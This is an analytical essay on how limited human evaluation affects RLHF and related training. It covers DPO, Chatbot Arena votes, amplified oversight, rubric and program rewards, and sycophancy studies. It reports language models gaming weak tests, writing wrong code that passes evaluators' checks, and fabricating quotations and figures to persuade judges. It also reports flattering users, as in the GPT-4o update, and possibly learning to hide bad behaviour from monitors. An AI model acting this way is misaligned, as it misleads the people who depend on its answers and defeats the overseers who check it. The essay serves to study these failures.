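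The formula has no term for what the labeler can see or understand. Rafailov and colleagues assume that an inaccessible "latent reward model" generates people's preferences, and they also call it the ground-truth reward. Christiano and colleagues allowed in 2017 for a 10 percent chance that the labeler answers at random, but Rafailov and colleagues leave out even that.

In their introduction, Rafailov and colleagues say they want a model to know about a misconception that half of all people believe, without asserting it half the time. Suppose labelers compare the misconception with its correction and each picks the one she believes. If they divide evenly, the formula gives both answers the same reward, so training leaves their relative odds unchanged. If 70 percent believe the misconception, it gets the higher reward. If the model was equally likely to give either answer before training,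 an exact fit makes the misconception 2.3 times as likely as the correction when β is 1, and about 4,800 times as likely when β is 0.1. The paper's experiments used both values.

The DPO researchers tested the method on movie reviews, summaries of Reddit posts and single-turn conversations. For the summaries, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human-written reference about 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for standard reinforcement learning. To check GPT-4, the researchers compared its judgments with those of volunteers. When judging DPO against reinforcement learning, the volunteers agreed with each other 65 percent of the time and with GPT-4 67 or 70 percent of the time, depending on GPT-4's instructions. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 was a reasonable stand-in for people, but this agreement doesn't show whether people's judgments were correct.

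The limitations paragraph lists open questions about how DPO behaves on new kinds of input, whether it over-optimizes, how it works with larger models, and how to get better judgments from automated systems. It doesn't discuss what the labelers could judge. This omission matters little for the summaries, since a labeler can read the post being summarized. But the conversations cover anything "from a question about astrophysics to a request for relationship advice", and Anthropic's 2022 crowdworkers labeled them. Bai and colleagues had mostly let those workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

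Most of the DPO paper claims only that DPO is a simpler way to fit preferences, which doesn't depend on the preferences being right. But the paper also calls learning from preferences a "powerful, scalable framework for training capable, aligned language models". That claim goes beyond what the experiments show, and the limitations paragraph doesn't narrow it.

Some later work keeps the formula's vocabulary. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) still defines the reward as a "latent true reward function representing human preferences". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists five limitations of the Bradley-Terry formula but does not include among them that the judge may lack knowledge. The five are that the formula can't represent ties, assumes consistent rankings, ignores which alternatives were available, reduces all qualities to one number, and favors long responses.

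*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) comes closer to the caveat. It warns that a reward model learns which response won but not why, so it may reward detail or a polite tone even where these are irrelevant. The paper attributes this error to the reward model, but a labeler who is impressed by detail would produce the same result.

### Rankings based on user votes

Public rankings use the same formula to compare finished models. On the website Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The visitor can ask about anything and needs no qualifications, so such a ranking could easily reward answers that are convincing but wrong.

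For *Chatbot Arena* (2024), graduate students rejudged the answers from a random sample of 160 battles without knowing which model wrote them. These experts checked facts with a search engine and took three to five minutes per comparison.

| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Agreement of users with each expert | Agreement between experts | GPT-4 Turbo's win rate by users' votes | Its win rate by each expert's votes |
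|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8% and 77.8% | 89.8% | 81.2% | 89.4% and 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.8% and 83.1% | 79.4% | 76.3% | 82.5% and 89.4% |

The researchers put the gap between the two kinds of agreement at 5 to 10 percentage points and attributed most of it to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. In individual matchups it ranged from about 14 points against Llama-2-13B to 1 point against GPT-3.5 Turbo. Users still ranked the models in the right order, and the researchers concluded that the votes were of decent quality.

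The paper keeps the caveat by measuring the evaluators' limit, though its limitations section covers other matters, such as the many hobbyists among the voters and the lack of any safety assessment. GPT-4 Turbo was so much stronger than both opponents that overlooked errors couldn't change the order, but such errors could matter when models are closely matched. Suppose two models are equally good except that in 10 percent of comparisons, one makes a factual error that users don't notice. Users would split their votes evenly, while careful checkers would give the more accurate model 55 percent.

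Others who use the ranking can drop the caveat. *Auto-Arena* (2024) proposes having AI models hold the battles and judge them. It treats Chatbot Arena scores as a "trustworthy indicator of human preferences and general capabilities" and reports a 91.67 percent rank correlation with those scores across nine models. The fact-checked sample did not establish that the votes indicate general capabilities as well as preferences.

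The voters' standards also change. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that stayed the same from May 2023 to August 2024. "Both are bad" votes averaged 17.1 percent, and their share for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5 percent in 2023 to 23.3 percent in 2024. It rose among returning voters, tracked by network address, and newcomers were harsher the later they arrived. The stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024.

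A developer who trains on labels such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable" would be mixing different standards if the labels came from different years. Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift by estimating how harsh voters were each month from votes on other unchanged models. They count both a higher bar for acceptance and closer reading that finds more flaws as pickiness. If later voters were reading more closely, earlier voters had missed flaws. Stable comparisons don't show whether voters pick the right answer, since a constant blind spot would also produce a stable ranking.

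### The caveat in research plans

OpenAI stated the limit most directly in its research plan, *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), published three months before ChatGPT. The plan says RLHF has a fundamental limitation because "it assumes that humans can accurately evaluate the tasks our AI systems are doing", and warns that models might learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear. It proposes training AI assistants to help people evaluate, mainly through recursive reward modeling. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), published two months before the plan, gave this approach some support by reporting that larger models improved more at writing critiques than at writing the summaries they criticized. The plan acknowledges that assistants could amplify their own subtle biases.

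The same plan treats the limit mostly as a future problem. OpenAI wrote that "today humans are pretty good at this" and that most tasks customers bring to its models aren't very hard to supervise. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) places the limit further in the future. It states that people "won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us", so current techniques will not scale. It announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would have 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured and four years to solve the alignment of such systems. OpenAI described the team's work as an addition to its existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT.

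Casper and colleagues treat evaluators' limits as a present problem. Besides the missed errors in summaries, they cite a 2022 study in which people overlooked security vulnerabilities that AI coding assistants had introduced. They also cite evidence that people paid for knowledge work increasingly pass it to chatbots, so feedback collected as human judgment may come from a chatbot. They write that research and product teams know about many of RLHF's shortcomings, but that little public work had set them out systematically. They propose that companies disclose details of how they use RLHF so that outsiders can audit it.

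*Llama 2* and the DPO paper fit a pattern in which the caveat moved after 2022 from papers on methods to separate research plans, but the ChatGPT announcement and *Chatbot Arena* don't. The separation also existed before 2022. In 2017, OpenAI described the robot hand that fooled its evaluators in a blog post but left it out of the accompanying paper on the method. The change after 2022 was that more people used the methods, and many of them had no reason to read the plans.

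### Amplified oversight and the 2016 problem

Google DeepMind included the limit among the basic assumptions of its safety plan. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect no fundamental barrier to stop AI from exceeding human ability, and say that supervision becomes harder as the gap in ability between system and overseer widens. For sufficiently powerful systems, their approach therefore uses AI to help people with oversight, which they call amplified oversight.

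Shah and colleagues give an example of misalignment that is close to Christiano's problem. In it, an AI system gives confident answers that withstand scrutiny from human overseers, although it knows they are wrong. Their definition of "knows" includes a bias that the model has absorbed as a kind of instinct. This addresses part of an objection that one commenter raised against Christiano in 2016, that training might reinforce a misleading habit without the agent planning to mislead anyone.

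Christiano assumed an overseer smarter than the agent and showed that she could still miss what the agent knew about its own output. Shah and colleagues instead start with an overseer weaker than the agent and look for ways to strengthen her. Strengthening her would not by itself solve Christiano's 2016 problem, because capable assistants may not find the source of a copied essay either.

DeepMind's plan has a second line of defense, which doesn't depend on correct training rewards. It treats the AI system as an untrusted insider, restricts its access, and monitors what it does. Shah and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid training on the monitor's findings, because the system could learn to hide bad behavior instead of stopping it. This would give up some training feedback to keep one evaluator that the system hasn't learned to satisfy.

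### Whether every paper needs the caveat

A paper about present tasks doesn't have to repeat a limit that applies to harder ones. DPO is largely a simpler way to train a model on human preferences, so a paper introducing it need not discuss whether those preferences reflect good judgment. Its summarization results would stand even if the labelers couldn't judge answers about astrophysics. OpenAI made a similar point about products when it said that most customers' tasks are easy to supervise.

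Some tasks were already too hard for labelers to judge. InstructGPT's labelers had instructions to skip requests they lacked the expertise to judge, and OpenAI's labelers missed most of the flaws planted in short summaries. A method for fitting preferences also works on any set of comparisons, so its users can apply it to medical or legal answers without changing the code. Omitting the caveat is defensible for experiments on tasks that labelers can check, but not for *Llama 2*'s general claim that people can judge work they couldn't produce themselves. A single sentence about factual questions would have narrowed that claim.

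### Rewards from programs, rubrics and model graders

Anthropic notes that the usual approach to training works well where developers can reliably distinguish good outputs from bad ones. Since 2025, much research has concentrated on tasks where a program can do this, by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with an answer key or by running code on tests. Nobody has to read each attempt, and a confident tone does not raise the score. In Google DeepMind's experiment on debate training, the model rewarded by an answer checker did better than the models judged by a weaker model.

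For tasks without an answer key, developers can write a rubric, a list of criteria that a model applies to each response. Rafailov and colleagues describe an early version in Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, where people's only supervision of the model's labels was a written text. A developer can also ask a model which of two responses is better without giving it detailed criteria. These methods leave people with different decisions:

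| Source of the reward | What it decides for each output | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Whether an answer matches the key or code passes its tests | Whether the key is right and the tests cover what users need |
| Rubric applied by a model | Whether a response meets each listed criterion | Whether the list covers everything important and the model applies it correctly |
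| Model grader | Which response is better | Whether its verdicts are right |

Suppose a developer wants a program that calculates shipping costs, and she writes 20 tests for it, none of which includes an order of zero items. Code that crashes on such an order can still pass every test and earn full reward. The developer has become the overseer, and her omission is a systematic error that training can exploit. A program that checks only final answers also rewards faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. A rubric for medical advice may reward an answer for mentioning side effects, but the grader needs medical knowledge to tell whether it named the right ones.

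People usually validate model graders by comparing their judgments with human judgments. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) measured how often models agreed with 58 expert-level labelers, mostly graduate students, and with ordinary Arena voters. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which proposes a statistical test for replacing human annotators with models, reports how often a model's labels match the annotators' majority vote. A grader scores higher on such measures when it repeats a common human mistake than when it corrects it.

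*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) kept the caveat even though it replaced human evaluators with a model. It used GPT-4o to write model answers, rate every candidate, and judge the final test, in which GPT-4o was also one of the opponents. The paper says that it includes no human study and that part of the measured gain may reflect similarity to GPT-4o instead of better answers. One trained model gained 13.6 points against GPT-4o on the test with GPT-4o as the teacher, and 8.4 points when an open model did the rating instead. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the difference came from better ratings and how much from GPT-4o favoring answers like its own.

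Human judgment is still needed where nobody can write a complete test, as with advice, essays, the importance of a research result, or a plan whose effects take years to appear. Anthropic suggests studying whether models trained only on easy tasks, where labels are trustworthy, also do well on hard ones. Training this way would avoid rewarding mistakes on tasks that people can't judge, but developers would still need a way to check whether it had worked.

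Developers' statements about their evaluators now also cover the systems that monitor a model at work. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026, it acknowledged that the model's written reasoning is harder to monitor, which is a caveat about an automated overseer.

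## What training on unaided human judgment produced in later tests

OpenAI described in 2017 how training had rewarded a robot hand for a false appearance, but this was a single anecdote. Measuring the effect in language models requires tasks where researchers know the right answer but evaluators have trouble finding it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran such a test with 45 human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024).

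### Higher approval without higher accuracy

One task was to answer questions about long passages, averaging about 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The other task was to write Python programs for difficult algorithmic problems. Wen and colleagues used small models with 7 billion parameters and trained them with reinforcement learning on three different rewards:

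- **Questions, general reward:** a reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes
- **Questions, task-specific reward:** a reward model fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments
- **Programs:** full reward for passing the two easiest of a problem's tests, which number 34 on average

The programming reward used two tests to imitate human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. It correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as human verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

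Once the model had been trained, 35 freelancers judged the answers. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
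|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The last column counts only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the later mistakes weren't on harder problems. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

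Evaluators tried at least as hard when judging the trained model. They used the full three minutes on answers from both versions, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540). The trained model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. In a question about academic publishing, it made up quotations full of economic figures, and an evaluator cited those figures as the reason for agreeing. Evaluators also became more likely to accept a wrong answer with full confidence, which is a problem for any plan to rely only on confident verdicts.

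Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training, some passed every test the evaluator tried. One of these passed only 26.8 percent of the full test set for its problem. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent, but it was easier to read and evaluators found its error. The trained model's wrong programs generally had a more complicated structure, so evaluators had to rely more on their own tests.

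Christiano's oracle model, in which an easy shortcut passes the same test as honest work, predicts this pattern. In this experiment, a program that handles only the two easiest tests gets the same reward as a correct one and is easier to write. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

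However, the informed oversight problem concerns an agent that knows something its overseer doesn't, and the experiment does not show that these models knew their answers were wrong. Wen and colleagues tried a type of probe that had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on their own models. The probe may have missed the knowledge, or the models may not have had it. One of Christiano's commenters had raised the second possibility in 2016.

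The study covered two tasks, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors. It also does not show what would happen with larger models, which can argue more persuasively but also find the right answer more often.

### A failed replication

A later review of the code weakened the question-answering results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the software had truncated the passages during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 percent of the truncated passages contained too little information to answer the question. The reward models did not see the passages at all. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly. When the reviewers reran the training with the general reward, the model chose the same answer letter about 98 percent of the time.

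An appendix to the original paper lists the training inputs without the passage, but the paper doesn't discuss the omission. Wen and colleagues told the reviewers that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators have limited information too. That is a reasonable defense of using a reward model that can't check the passage, but it doesn't explain why the model being trained couldn't read it either.

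Chandna and colleagues then gave both the model and the reward model the full passage. They also switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas it had stayed near 50 percent in the original experiment. When they kept the other changes but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance.

They repeated only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation, so they can't say whether people would still accept the remaining wrong answers. The programming result is better supported, though it comes from only ten evaluators. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read.

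In the question-answering task, neither team tested the case closest to Christiano's, in which the agent has read the whole passage and its judge has not. The agent and judge both lacked most or all of the passage in the original experiment, and both had it in the corrected one. Google DeepMind's debate-training experiment provides some related evidence. Without a critic, its model learned to fool a weaker AI judge that could read the whole problem.

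### Agreement with the user

Evaluators also reward qualities other than correctness. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied agreement with the user's views. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness data Anthropic collected for its 2022 assistant. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, and the researchers then estimated how much each feature affected labelers' choices. No feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs consistently had one of the largest effects, but truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred.

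In another experiment, a user stated one of 266 misconceptions and asked for comment. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a persuasive response that agreed with the user above a brief correction 95 percent of the time. The comparison was uneven, because the agreeing response was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, while a person had written the correction. When the correction also explained the mistake, it usually scored higher than the agreeing response, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response still scored higher 45 percent of the time.

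When crowdworkers compared a response that agreed with a misconception to one that corrected it and explained why, they also tended to prefer the correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They couldn't look anything up. The mistaken beliefs weren't their own, so the agreement didn't flatter them.

Optimizing for human preferences had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-*n* sampling with Claude 2's reward model reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy that Sharma and colleagues measured. Two kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so human preferences were not the only cause.

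In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) revised the finding about labelers, arguing that agreement is sycophantic only when the user's claim calls for correction. They used an AI grader to judge how valid users' claims were and how far each response agreed with them. The grader matched the majority of three human judges on 92 percent of 299 test items.

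| Preference data | Preferred response agreed more | Preferred response agreed less | Difference | Difference for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena users | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment, annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

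The preference for agreement was weak overall, and often strongest where agreement was appropriate. Chatbot Arena users were an exception on invalid claims about morals or relationships. The researchers suggest that the datasets differ partly because of how people were asked to judge, since Arena users may pick the response they personally like.

A weak preference in the data can have a large effect after training. Excluding ties, the preferred response in Anthropic's data was the more agreeable one about 59 percent of the time. If the responses were otherwise alike and training fitted these choices exactly, training with DPO would multiply the odds of the more agreeable response by about 1.4 when β is 1, and by about 35 when β is 0.1. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes this amplification mathematically, but it assumes unlimited data and perfect optimization, so it explains the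 direction of the effect better than its size in a real product.

Replacing labelers with an AI judge doesn't necessarily remove the pressure to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on rubrics that emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy, chosen because they were likely to increase inappropriate agreement. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained on rubrics that played those values down. Giving a model a profile of the user just before the question, without further training, had a larger effect, about 7 points on average across 14 models.

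### Confident wording

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to mark specific errors in model outputs and another to rate overall quality. Factual errors lowered the quality ratings much less than refusals to answer did.

The researchers then told models to write either cautiously or authoritatively. They collected crowdworkers' judgments of 1,500 outputs and carefully checked a sample themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive text. They also reported more factual errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious outputs tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

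Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show that tone caused the higher ratings, because a good answer may also sound more certain. The experiment on crowdworkers' errors is stronger evidence that tone affects evaluators, because the researchers changed the tone deliberately. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than a model from the company Cohere that received the same quality ratings. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, since the two models also differed in other ways.

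### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

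Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for it. OpenAI had to choose between the favorable measurements and the testers' subjective doubts, and it released the model because users had responded well. It later described that decision as "the wrong call".

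By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. OpenAI said in its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also planned to change its training methods and give users more control over the model's personality.

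The second post, on May 2, announced changes to the release process. OpenAI would test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when user tests looked good.

Users' approval had served both as a reward in training and as a reason to release the model. OpenAI's researchers had warned against this kind of overlap in 2019. The users who tried the update may not have been the ones whose ratings had trained it, but they could share a liking for agreeable answers, so their approval was a poor check on training that rewarded approval. The expert testers judged by a different standard, and their vague impression turned out to be more informative.

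OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't publish measurements that separate their effects, so the episode can't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed. The ratings also came from users judging replies to their own messages, not from paid labelers. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for user feedback has misled people in real products, but they think labelers' feedback differs in an important way.

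### When feedback and criticism help

Human feedback has also made models more truthful. On tasks where labelers could check the output against a text, OpenAI's 2019 summarization models and InstructGPT both made fewer false statements than the models they started from. The corrected replication of the question-answering experiment fits this pattern, because its reward model could read the passage. Most versions of InstructGPT also improved on TruthfulQA, which provides no source text, so labelers' own knowledge may sometimes be enough to make a model more truthful.

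An AI critic may help where labelers can't easily check an output. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) write that RLHF "is fundamentally limited by the capacity of humans to correctly evaluate model output". At OpenAI, they trained critics, known as CriticGPT, to point out problems in code written by other models. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the critics' comments to human comments in 63 percent of cases. The critics also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code.

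"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" reports that critic models found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data rated "flawless", mostly in tasks that didn't involve code. This is direct evidence that reviewers had missed errors in the training data for a widely used product.

The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a reviewer to reject sound code. Contractors working with critics caught about as many bugs as critics alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so the contractors mainly helped by filtering out false alarms. The number of bugs caught is stronger evidence than the 63 percent preference, because people may prefer a criticism that only sounds right. OpenAI trained the critics with RLHF too, which to some extent rewards such criticisms.

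Code is a favorable case for help from a critic, because a reported bug is usually easier to confirm than a criticism of medical advice or a long-term plan. A critic that helps reviewers catch more bugs in existing code might also become less helpful during training, since the model being trained could learn to write bugs that both the critic and the reviewer miss.
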